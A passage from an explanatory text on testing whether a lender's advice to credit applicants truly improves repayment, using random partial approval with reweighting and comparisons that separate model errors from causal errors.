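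If lending to everyone in the trial is too expensive, the lender can approve one in ten of the remaining applicants at random and count each of these loans ten times. The 550 people who ignored the advice include 100 careful applicants and 450 others, so 55 of them get loans and about 10 or 11 repay. Counting each repayment ten times approximates the 105 people who would have repaid if the lender had approved all 550. Adding the 195 gives 300 out of 1,000. If the lender also approved a random one in ten of a second group that received no advice, about 30 per cent of those borrowers would repay too, and the apparent benefit disappears. This estimate is less precise than with full approval, so the groups have to be larger than in the table.

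The lender can also compare the people who acted in the trial with ordinary borrowers who already had the same features. If the ordinary borrowers also repay less often than the model predicted, there is a model error, as with change B. If only the people who acted repay less often than predicted, there is a causal error, as with the P.O. box. This second comparison is safest within the trial's random design, since people who choose to act may differ from the rest. The lender can also use it to anticipate whether the advice will stop working after the next refit, which happens when people who followed it repay less often than others with the same application.
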